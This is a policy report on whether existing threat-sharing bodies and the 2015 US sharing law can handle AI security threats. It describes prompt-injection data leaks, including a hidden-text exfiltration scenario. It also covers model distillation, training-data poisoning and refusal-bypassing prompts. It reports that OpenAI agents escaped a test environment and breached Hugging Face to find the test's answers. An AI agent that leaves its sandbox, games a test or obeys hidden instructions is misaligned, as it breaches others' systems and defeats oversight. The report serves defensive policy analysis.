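# Sharing information on AI-related security threats: can existing cyber institutions do it, or are new ones needed?

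## What has to be shared, and who needs it

Threat information sharing means telling other organisations about attacks, weaknesses and failures so that they can protect themselves. The information may include signs of an attack, an attacker's methods or a remedy. In 1998, the US government asked industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies that collect this information and pass it on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that share certain kinds of threat information. Both the ISACs and the 2015 Act date from a time when the main worry was break-ins to ordinary computer networks.

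Whether they will also do for artificial intelligence is a matter of dispute. In July 2022 research centers at Georgetown and Stanford brought together security specialists, lawyers and officials to discuss flaws in AI systems. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported that the participants saw no need for a separate set of procedures: the existing ones for software flaws were probably broad enough, with some adjustment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came out the other way. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what AI security most needs, and information sharing came second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Their preferred remedy is a dedicated organisation. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security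 testing. The paper's conflict statement names testing, auditing and standards as the recommendations that could bring the company business, and does not name information sharing.)

The two groups' views are closer than they look. The 2022 participants also complained that they had no trusted forum where they could report an attack on an AI system and have some protection. They thought the old procedures could handle flaws, but they did not think anyone was handling incidents.

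### Indicators, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

An indicator is a trace that lets others recognise an attack, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Security teams exchange indicators automatically, using a common format called STIX and a transport protocol called TAXII. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding fields to STIX for attacks specific to AI, so that existing systems could carry information about them.

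A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. The usual way to deal with one is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and waits for a fix before going public. The flaw then gets an identifier in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. This process is harder to apply to AI systems. Musser and colleagues noted that fixing a flaw may require expensive retraining that makes the model perform somewhat worse, and that a fix may not be possible at all. A flaw may also disappear when the model is updated with new data, or exist only in one customer's adapted copy. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, few would use the term for wearing sunglasses to confuse a face recognition system, even though this manipulates the system's input.

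An incident is an event in which a system was attacked or misused, or caused harm. A near miss is an event that stopped short of harm, for example because a filter blocked data from leaving the system. People can learn much the same lessons from near misses as from incidents, with less embarrassment. But no customer complains and no service goes down, so a near miss is forgotten unless somebody decides to write it up.

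### Four kinds of threat

The most familiar kind is attackers using AI against ordinary systems. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the office that audits the federal government for Congress, describes a case from February 2026. A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, and used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity. Victims of such a campaign see the break-in but may never learn that the attacker used AI. The AI companies have the attacker's requests but cannot easily see whose devices were breached, and if the attacker uses several services, each company has only some of the requests. Victims can change their passwords, but only the AI companies can close the attacker's accounts.

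One form of attack on AI systems is prompt injection, in which an AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in the text it is given to read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a firm's mail and files, send data to an outsider without a click from the victim. Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by June (Willison, 2025). Outsiders knew of the flaw first, but Microsoft could fix it for every customer because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The same thing happened in August 2026 with another Copilot flaw, found by the security firm Varonis. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the flaw received a CVE number and Microsoft repaired it on its own side.

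An attacker can poison training data by planting examples that make the finished model misbehave. The developer is most likely to notice, if anyone does, but whoever hosts the dataset is better placed to remove the poisoned data. The developer or its cloud host may also spot someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a government may know of the plan earlier, from intelligence it cannot readily show to a private company. Gekker and colleagues cite the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

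A rival can also copy much of a model without breaking in anywhere, by asking it questions in bulk and training another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million such exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. This account comes from Anthropic, which was the target and competes with those companies. Still, the case illustrates which organizations hold which information. Anthropic saw the pattern in its own traffic, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors. It then passed technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, who could look for the same accounts and payment methods on their side.

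The third kind of information is about ordinary software flaws found by AI, which differ from other flaws only in who finds them and how many arrive together. In July 2026, according to Willison (2026), an OpenAI agent found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and the release notes for an update list eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. Whoever runs the AI knows about a flaw first, but only the software's maker can write the repair, which every customer then has to install. A maker with few staff can handle eight reports but perhaps not eight hundred, so the US government launched Gold Eagle that month, a central office to receive and sort flaws found with AI.

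The agent had been looking for a way out of a test, so it is an example of the last kind, AI agents that act outside their limits. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an autonomous agent that had taken many thousands of separate actions. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and that it had been evaluating them at the time. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models had escaped a closed test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first, but only OpenAI could explain what it was. Even then,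 the two companies described different routes into the system.

### One leak and its possible recipients

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI assistant that can read its shared files. A supplier sends a tender document containing a line of white text on a white page. When an employee asks for a summary, the assistant treats the invisible line as part of the request, looks up the firm's contracts, and writes their contents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's screen then fetches the image, which sends the contents to the attacker's server. An hour later a colleague opens the same document, but this time the firm's network filter blocks the unknown server and the contents don't leak.

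That morning produced every type of threat information. The hidden line and the server's address are indicators. The vulnerability is that the assistant follows instructions in documents and can send data out. The leak of the contracts is an incident, and the colleague's blocked request is a near miss. The firm could share this information with quite a few people.

| Recipient | What it could do | Where its reach ends |
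|---|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | Change the product on its own servers for all customers; obtain a CVE number | A fix may take months, and other customers may hear nothing meanwhile |
| The model's developer, if that is another company | Retrain the model or restrict what it may do | Does not control how the maker connected the assistant to the firm's files |
| The supplier | Find out how the line got into the document; warn others who received it | Knows only its own contacts |
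| The ISAC for the firm's industry | Send the hidden line and the address to members within hours | Members only |
| CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Warn many industries at once; press the maker for a fix | Cannot repair the product |
| The police | Look for the attacker | An investigation does not by itself warn anyone |
| The clients named in the contracts | Limit the damage to themselves | Can do nothing about the flaw |

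Reporting to the maker first went badly in a real case close to this one. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by the researcher Håkon Måløy, describes hidden instructions in a document that made Copilot alter the figures in a new Word report and copy the instructions into it, so that the report could infect the next one. Måløy told Microsoft on March 6, 2026. A fix in April blocked the original wording, but a new wording worked on the same day Måløy confirmed the fix. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model in July, and a day later the attack worked again on an even newer model. After 144 days Måløy published the method without the working text, reasoning that customers cannot reduce their exposure to a danger they don't know about.

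For the engineering firm, a description of the method will stay useful longer than the exact hidden line, which is the easiest thing to circulate but may be worthless within a day. The usual argument for keeping quiet until a fix exists also weakens when no lasting fix is in sight. Repairs do work against particular attack routes. In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more ways to make Copilot leak data, all already closed, with no customers known to have been harmed. But the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year before, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its verdict that "too little progress has been made."

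The firm might well tell nobody. Its clients could sue over the contracts, or leave. A warning would take staff time and embarrass the firm, while most of the benefit would go to other firms, some of them competitors. It may fear that details will reach attackers before a fix reaches customers, which is a legitimate concern but can also serve as an excuse. It may also never understand what happened. Musser and colleagues pointed out that recognising an attack on an AI system can take machine learning expertise that many security teams lack, and when an assistant does something odd with a document, it is easy to dismiss it as a mistake.

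### Sharing by choice and reporting by law

Nearly all the sharing in the table is voluntary. Peers who share by choice can do it early, before they have all the facts, and can include near misses. The weakness is that the organisation with the worst news has the most reason to withhold it. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), when a federal task force met in November 2026 to discuss AI-powered attacks on banks, energy companies and emergency services, it considered ways to encourage these organisations to report.

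A legal duty to report can reach companies that are reluctant to share information, but it covers only the events specified in the law. Two members of Congress introduced a bill of this kind, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model that hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. Events that occur during structured testing would be exempt. The engineering firm's leak falls far short of these criteria, and the Hugging Face breach might also have been exempt because it began in a test. Required reports also go to an authority, which might not warn anyone else.

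### Four tests for any arrangement

Coverage means which threats and organisations an arrangement includes. Gekker and colleagues argue that existing channels do not consistently record AI incidents and share them among competing developers and the companies that use their models, so a failure one organisation discovers stays unknown to the rest until it recurs. Part of the problem is that the American system is organised by industry, and AI is not a designated critical sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make it one, with CISA in charge, which would give AI companies access to a range of federal services.

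Incentives are the reasons an organization has to share information, such as warnings received in return, access to help, a good reputation, or penalties for not sharing. Without them, a body can have excellent formal coverage and still receive no information.

Legal protection matters because a report can expose the organization that files it to lawsuits, regulatory action, and public release of information it submitted in confidence. Antitrust law also restricts what competitors may tell one another. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on covert tampering with models, warns that existing exemptions may not cover exchanges about poisoned training data. That uncertainty alone may lead a company's lawyers to advise against sharing.

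Working capacity means staff, speed and trust among both those who send information and those who receive it. Many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and a warning does little good if nobody has time to read it. At the federal level, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. Speed may be the hardest part. The agent that broke into Hugging Face moved through several of the company's internal clusters in one weekend, and OpenAI did not announce whose models were involved until five days after Hugging Face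 disclosed the breach.

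## Sector sharing centers and the economics of withholding, 1998 to 2015

One of the engineering firm's options was the ISAC for its industry. These centers date from May 22, 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, an order on protecting critical infrastructure. Private companies owned most of that infrastructure, so the government depended on them to learn of attacks. Officials planned to press the owners to create a center that would collect reports from companies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and to an enlarged warning center at the FBI (Clinton Administration, 1998). It would also relay government warnings to companies. The suggested model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Like the CDC, the new center would have technical experts who gathered statistics and looked for patterns,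 and it would not regulate or prosecute anyone.

Two choices the administration made in 1998 still shape the system. It made participation voluntary, planning to regulate only if the market clearly failed, and it assigned each industry its own federal department: the Treasury for banks, the Energy Department for electricity, and the Commerce Department for information and communications. The white paper mentions a single center for sharing information within and between industries, but the industries built separate ones. The administration expected lawyers to object and ordered studies of liability and other legal obstacles, which Congress did not address until the 2015 Act.

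### How a warning moves through the financial center

The financial industry founded its center, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Under its current *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, only regulated financial firms and industry associations can be full members. Regulators cannot enter the sharing channels, where banks may admit mistakes they do not want their examiners to see. The exception is for staff who need the warnings to protect the regulator's own systems.

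Fees have always depended on the level of service. CU Times' *FS/ISAC a Good Deal for Financial Services Security* (2004) described a free basic package with critical alerts and an anonymous portal for reporting incidents, and four paid packages costing from $750 to $49,950 a year. A firm's tier now depends on its industry and size. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most critical notices.

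By 2016 the center had more than 7,000 members, over 3,200 of which had joined since January 2014. In CU Times' *FS-ISAC Chief Addresses Information Sharing* (2016), its president said this was largely because banking regulators had recommended membership. But the regulators can't read the alerts, and a bank can follow their recommendation, receive every alert and never report anything itself.

Suppose a hidden line in a document causes a member bank's AI assistant to leak data, as happened at the engineering firm. The bank's security team logs in to the center's platform, describes the hidden line and the attacker's server, and chooses a label that sets how widely the information may be shared. Software confirms that the report comes from a member, extracts the server's address, and compares it with earlier reports and commercial databases. Analysts assess the report and prepare an alert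 describing the threat, its severity and a recommended remedy. The alert does not name the bank unless the bank agrees.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a color code that many security organizations use. At the financial center the colors have these meanings:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the recipients whom the source has specified |
| AMBER | Staff of member firms who need to know, and their service providers if a contract binds them to secrecy |
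| GREEN | Also peers and trusted partners in government and critical infrastructure, but not through public channels |
| WHITE (CLEAR in the newer version of the protocol) | Anyone |

A report without a label counts as AMBER, and a firm that leaves the center must still respect the labels. The center shares nothing with its government partners without the source's explicit permission. These rules make it safer for a bank to report a threat, but they also keep most warnings within the industry. Another bank could share an AMBER alert with the maker of the AI assistant if its contract with the maker covers confidentiality, but not with a hospital that uses the same assistant.

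Somebody still has to read a prose alert and type the server's address into a filter. STIX removes that step by recording each item in fixed fields, such as the pattern to look for, the period during which it is valid, and the attacker or malicious program it belongs to. A member's software uses TAXII to download new records from the center's server, so the filter can block the address automatically. Banking Exchange's *FS-ISAC automates threat assessments* describes an early version of this system, a repository that the center spent 18 months designing with its members to distribute threat information in near real time. Members with access to the feed don't necessarily use it, and FS-ISAC closes automated accounts that have been idle for 90 days.

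This system only partly suits the bank's leak. A filter can block the server's address in seconds, but a person has to read the description of the method, which stays useful longer.

Companies outside the recognized industries had no obvious center to join. In 2015 President Obama issued an executive order that encouraged information sharing and analysis organizations (ISAOs), a looser category that includes the ISACs but also allows regional and cross-industry groups. *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) counted more than 70 ISAOs, over half formed since 2015. (The title refers to the 2015 Act, not the agency.) The category would not exclude AI developers or their customers.

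### Why a member might keep quiet

None of this explains why the first bank would report anything, since its own data has already leaked. The problem appeared early. In GAO's *Information Sharing* (2001), established sharing organizations described new members' initial reluctance as one of their most difficult challenges. In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC.

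Those survey figures come from Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, who built a mathematical model of the decision. There are two firms. Firm 1 would lose an amount L₁ in a breach. It spends x₁ on security and shares a fraction θ₁ of what that spending produces, such as methods of detecting attacks. Firm 2 does likewise. The probability that firm 1 suffers a breach, P₁, falls as its own spending rises and as more arrives from firm 2, though each additional dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimize its expected loss plus its security bill:

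P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

It stops when another dollar of security would save exactly one dollar of expected losses.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects the recipient as much as a dollar it spends itself. If two identical firms that would each spend 10 alone are made to share half of what they learn, each spends 6.67, a third less, and is just as safe as before, because its own 6.67 plus half of its partner's 6.67 equals 10.

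If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 receives nothing and has to spend 10 again. Half of that 10 reaches firm 1, which can cut its own spending from 6.67 to 5. Firm 1 gains from withholding, even though sharing costs nothing in the model, because a partner that receives no help spends more on security and so has more to pass on. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each is back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms left to choose would share nothing.

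They also showed that sharing, if somebody could enforce it at no cost, would always reduce each firm's total costs but would not always make the firms safer. In one of their numerical examples, the chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 1.85 to 1.94 in a thousand, because the firm cuts its own security spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm's total costs fall, but the customers whose data it holds face a higher risk. Even with enforced sharing, the firms spend too little on security, because neither counts the benefit of its spending to the other.

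As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and paying it back a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then pay for the losses it caused others by withholding information, and if all firms behaved well the payments would cancel out. The sharing center would need to know each member's losses and how well that member's defenses work, which is more than most companies know about themselves. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies tied to sharing, subsidized insurance and regulation, but warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

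In the model, sharing costs nothing and neither firm profits when the other is attacked, which makes sharing look easier than it is. The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because the firms play only once and a firm that stays silent never has to deal with its partner again. It fits information that firms spend money to produce, such as a detection method, better than information that comes from bad luck, such as a report that an AI assistant has leaked contracts. A firm that gets a detection method for free may well spend less, but a report of a leak could just as easily lead it to spend more.

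### When customers care about security

The model also leaves out customers' choice between the two firms. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds it. One of the paper's examples is the IT-ISAC, which 19 leading technology companies announced in January 2001. Some members sold security products, so what they shared could affect their sales.

Two rivals sell similar products. They first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then they set prices. The quantity that firm 1 sells is

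q₁ = a₁ − b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + B₁

Here a₁ is the basic demand for the firm's product. Sales fall with its own price p₁ and rise with its rival's price p₂. The number b₂ measures how readily customers treat the two products as substitutes, and B₁ is the effect of security on demand. Investing in security raises B₁, and so does information from the rival, because customers trust a firm that learns from others' breaches. But B₁ falls as the firm reveals more about its own breaches, since the information may leak. Gal-Or and Ghose had real leaks in mind. In January 2003 a security company, NGSS, broke with CERT, the government-sponsored center for reporting flaws, after accusing it of passing NGSS's findings to third parties that might compete with NGSS. Someone also intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

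A firm in this model still has a selfish reason to share. Its information makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can raise its price, which lets the firm raise its own. Up to a point, the firm gains more from the higher price than it loses from customers leaving because of leaks. The firms therefore share some information, but never all of it. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then gain more from weaker price competition, and large firms share more than small ones. Receiving information also leads a firm to invest more in security, whereas in the simple version of Gordon and colleagues' model it leads the firm to invest less. Even so, the firms share less than would maximize their combined profits, and fall even further short of what would be best for society.

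The reassuring result that firms will share some information depends on Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that, when nobody is sharing, the benefit of starting outweighs the cost of leaks. If one firm's disclosures instead frighten customers away from the other, neither shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that whatever firms share is true, and they consider only one industry. If shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, the rival can cut its prices, and the incentive to share weakens. Neither paper tests its predictions against data, and both end with a call for studies of what members report.

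Because part of the gain from sharing comes from higher prices, Gal-Or and Ghose wanted legislation that would let members coordinate on security but not on prices. FS-ISAC tries to separate the two by forbidding members to discuss their prices or business plans, or to recommend a coordinated boycott of any product. Members could warn each other that an AI assistant leaks data, but each would have to decide by itself whether to stop using it.

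### Two firms and one finding

A smaller example, again with illustrative numbers, shows which remedies work. Two firms, A and B, each have a finding worth 4 to the other. A firm that shares its finding loses 1 in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. If both share, each gains 4 and loses 1, for a net gain of 3. The table shows A's results under three sets of rules, and B's results mirror them.

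| Choices | Sharing costs 1 | A legal shield cuts the cost to 0.2 | Only firms that share receive findings; sharing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| A withholds, B shares | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A shares, B withholds | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no special rules, A does better by withholding whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared. The legal shield for sharers shrinks the advantage of withholding from 1 to 0.2 but does not remove it, because A still receives B's finding whether or not it contributes, and the law adds no penalty for withholding.

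Restricting access to firms that share removes the dilemma, because if B shares, A now gets 3 by sharing and nothing by withholding. The remaining problem is who goes first, since a firm that shares alone still loses 1. A center can solve this by holding each firm's finding until the other firm's arrives. The legal shield is also more useful with restricted access than on its own, because it reduces the possible loss from going first from 1 to 0.2.

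The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of about 35 security companies, requires its members to supply a certain amount of technical threat information every week. Daniel, who leads the alliance, credits the 2015 Act with giving it a legal basis, which fits the idea that legal shields and access rules work best together. A security company sees attacks on its customers all the time and can meet a weekly quota. A hospital might have one serious incident in several years, so a quota would shut it out when it most needed warnings. Quotas also measure volume, so a company could meet one with routine material while withholding its worst news.

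The financial center uses a gentler version. Members need a record of sharing to join the committee that sets the regional threat level, and passing on public news does not count as a submission. A small credit union can still receive critical notices without contributing anything. This is free riding in the models, but sending notices to such members is part of the work of a center that wants to protect the whole industry.

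Repeated dealings can serve the same purpose as an access rule. If B stops sharing for good once A withholds, A gains 1 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. Withholding is then worthwhile only if A values each round at less than a quarter of the one before it. But B has to notice that A is withholding, and a firm that reports nothing may have had nothing to report. Unattributed alerts make withholding harder to detect, because members can't see who contributed. The center usually can, which is one reason to have a center rather than a mailing list.

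### What the banks had in common

The example assumes that a finding is worth 4 to the other firm, which is plausible among banks. They run similar systems, so a remedy that works for one will probably work for another, and a criminal who has robbed one bank has good reason to try the same tools on others. Their security staff also meet repeatedly, on regional calls twice a month and at conferences, which gives banks another reason to share. The organizations that GAO reviewed said that trust takes time and personal relationships to build, and Nextgov's *Sharing key to combating threats* (2001) reported, from the same review, that clear written agreements help at the start.

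Frontier developers clearly deal with one another repeatedly, since there are few of them and they watch one another closely. They also share some attackers. Other companies confirmed seeing some of the same actors that Anthropic accused of copying its models. But when a developer's own model escapes from a test, there may be no outside attacker to unite against, and an honest account could reveal how the company trains its models or how capable the next one is. The developers form a common industry in that a lesson learned at one would often apply at another. But Gordon and colleagues assume that no firm profits from another's breach, which is doubtful here because a customer who loses faith in one model can switch to a rival's within days. Gal-Or and Ghose expect the most sharing when products are such close substitutes, but only if customers reward it. If news of one company's misbehaving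 agent makes buyers wary of all agents, their model predicts that companies will stay silent. Despite these incentives, developers have shared some information through channels of their own.

Their customers, by contrast, belong to different centers or to none, even though banks, hospitals and engineering firms may all use the same assistant and have the same flaw. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the government's July 2025 proposal for an AI-ISAC, argues that this division is an advantage because AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and each center knows how to adapt a warning to its own members. Existing centers also exchange information through a national council. IT-ISAC has an interest in the matter, since a new center would duplicate part of its work, but its argument is sound for attackers who use AI to write better phishing emails,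 because a bank and a hospital need different advice about those emails.

The case for sharing by sector is weaker when the flaw is in the assistant itself, because every customer needs the same warning and repair, whatever its industry. FS-ISAC has a working group on AI risk, so the bank in the example would have colleagues to tell. But under the default AMBER label, the engineering firm would hear nothing from them and would have to wait for the assistant's maker to warn its customers.

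## The 2015 law, what it protects and its repeated expiry

In the example of the two firms, a legal shield reduced the legal risk of sharing but still left each firm better off keeping quiet. American companies have had such a shield since Congress passed the 2015 Act in December of that year. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, traces the law to a series of attacks on private companies, including the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures and years of intellectual property theft by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

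The Act gives legal protections to companies that share information within its terms, but it does not require anyone to share information, warn others, or act on a warning. A company that shares outside those terms does not violate the Act and may be acting lawfully, but it has to rely on other laws for any protection.

### What counts as protected information

The protections apply to two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The current definitions are in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the government's online text of that part of the US Code. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

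- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that seems to be probing a system for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a method of getting a legitimate user to help defeat a security control without realizing it
- an attacker's remote control of compromised machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
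- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

Congress's definition is broader than the one security teams usually use, because it also covers the flaw, the attack method and the damage. It includes many near misses, since potential harm counts. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, is the main official guide to the Act. One of its examples is a manufacturer that finds malicious software on its network before the software has run. The guidance has no legal force, so a court could read the Act differently.

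The definition covers only "necessary" information, so the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside it, although indicators extracted from the drive would qualify. DHS and DOJ apply the same limit to bulk network logs. Background information, such as how a system behaved before someone compromised it, can qualify if a reader needs it to understand the threat.

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data. The definition excludes actions the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or license. The term "security vulnerability" is looser and covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat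 a security control, even if nobody has used it or suffered harm from it.

A defensive measure is anything applied to an information system that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Examples include a firewall rule and a signature that lets a filter recognize a phishing campaign. Congress excluded measures that break into, disable or substantially harm someone else's system without consent, so the Act does not protect hacking back.

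The sender must also have a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or a vulnerability. A company reporting an ordinary break-in always meets this requirement, but one reporting an AI-related threat may not, because the thing that needs protecting is sometimes not an information system.

### What the sender gets in return

The protections depend on who receives the information. The table follows DHS and DOJ's account of them.

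| Protection | Sharing with another company or an ISAC | Sharing with DHS through its approved channels | Sharing with another federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | Only in two situations |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Yes | Concerns only dealings between companies | Concerns only dealings between companies |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
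| Legal privilege and trade secrets survive | Not under the Act | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators may not use the information for enforcement | Not under the Act | Yes | Yes |

The Act's strongest protection is against lawsuits, but it is limited to claims over sharing information. A court must promptly dismiss such a claim if the sharing met the Act's terms. If the engineering firm told its ISAC about the hidden line in the tender document, its clients could not successfully sue it for doing so, but on a plain reading of the text, they could still sue it for leaking their contracts.

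The approved channels to DHS are simple to use. A company can email CISA, which is part of DHS, fill in a web form, or connect its software to Automated Indicator Sharing, a program that runs on STIX and TAXII. It does not need special wording to invoke the Act. DHS then automatically relays the information to six other parts of the government, including the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments. Automated Indicator Sharing withholds the sender's name from other participants unless the sender agrees to release it.

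A company that goes straight to an agency other than DHS usually loses the protection against lawsuits, even if that agency forwards the information to DHS at once, but keeps the law's other protections. The lawsuit protection still applies in two cases: when a regulated company writes to its own federal regulator about a threat, and when a company that has already reported an indicator to DHS or its regulator then discusses it with any federal agency, including the police. An AI developer that chose to report a flaw to NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, would therefore do better to email CISA first.

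The Act gives state and local governments that share information no protection against lawsuits and no antitrust exemption, unless they are running a utility. It protects sharing with a foreign company but not with a foreign government. For example, the Act would not protect an American developer that warned Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, although the warning could still be legal.

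The antitrust exemption covers companies that exchange threat indicators and defensive measures or help each other prevent or investigate an attack. It does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, or exchanging cost data, customer lists or plans for future competition. For ordinary cyber threats, the exemption mostly added certainty, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement repeated an analysis from 2000.

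The remaining protections cover information once the government has it. Journalists and competitors can't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act or its state equivalents. Handing it over does not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice. Regulators may not use it in an enforcement action against the sender, though they may draw on it when they write rules about the security of information systems. The Act gives no such assurance to a company that reveals a trade secret when warning a rival, so that company would need a contract. This could matter to frontier developers, since explaining how an attack on a model worked may also reveal how they built the model.

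In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows, at the time of sharing, to be unrelated to the threat. In a report about a phishing email, the address it came from and the message can usually stay, while the recipients' names usually have to go. The company can check by hand or with software. If it leaves in something it knew it should remove, it loses the Act's protections for that disclosure, but the Act imposes no penalty. It must also guard shared information against unauthorized access and follow any lawful restrictions that came with it, such as an AMBER label.

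Each transmission counts as a separate act, so a bank that reports properly to its ISAC stays protected even if the ISAC mishandles the report later. DHS and DOJ advise particular care with messages written by users, which are more likely to contain private information. Conversations with AI assistants, which this advice was not written about, are full of such messages, and people tell these assistants about their health, money and colleagues. A developer reporting an attack from its chat logs would have much more to remove than a bank reporting a server's address.

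### Seven AI cases

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the Act does not specifically address AI, though general wording can still cover it. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, quoted in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), thinks he could make a good argument that the current definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would like Congress to add terms for things like distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs.

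His remarks are the most direct expert judgment on the point, but he mentions only one of the seven cases below. The other verdicts are based on applying the law's text to the facts, using similar official examples where they exist, and no court decision supports them.

| Information to share | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials for a model account | Covered | Close parallels in DHS and DOJ's guidance |
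| Hidden-instruction attacks | Covered | Reading of the text, with a parallel in the guidance |
| Prompts that defeat a model's refusals | Doubtful | Reading of the text |
| Poisoned training data | Covered if an intruder altered the data; doubtful if the developer collected it from the open web | Reading of the text; *AI Integrity* also doubts that existing exemptions apply |
| Copying a model through its outputs | Doubtful | Daniel wants it added; the rest is a reading of the text |
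| A model's unexpected conduct in testing | Outside, unless the model attacks a system or reveals a flaw | Reading of the text |
| A warning about a dangerous new capability | Outside | Reading of the text |

Someone who logs in to a company's AI account with a stolen password is plainly making an unauthorized effort against the confidentiality of a system. The developer can share the login address, the method and a description of the damage. DHS and DOJ give the example of logins at odd hours from a rented server, and let the company include the user's normal login pattern for comparison. They accept that detecting an attack sometimes requires the exact account name, but otherwise the company should remove it.

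The engineering firm's leak through hidden instructions fits the definition in several ways. The white text is a method of exploiting a vulnerability, and the employee who asked for a summary is a legitimate user who unknowingly made it work. The assistant's weakness and the attacker's server also qualify. In one of DHS and DOJ's examples, an engineering company warns companies with similar assets by describing the types of files an intruder took. That example involves a conventional break-in, so applying it to an assistant extends it modestly.

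Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and users look for wording that gets around the refusal. Whether the Act covers a report of such wording seems to depend on what the refusal was meant to protect. If the prompt makes an assistant reveal another customer's files, it threatens the confidentiality of an information system, and the Act applies. If the prompt makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison, the danger is to people, and it is hard to say which information system the report protects. A prompt that produces malicious software falls between these cases because it does threaten information systems, but probably other people's computers rather than the assistant's own system.

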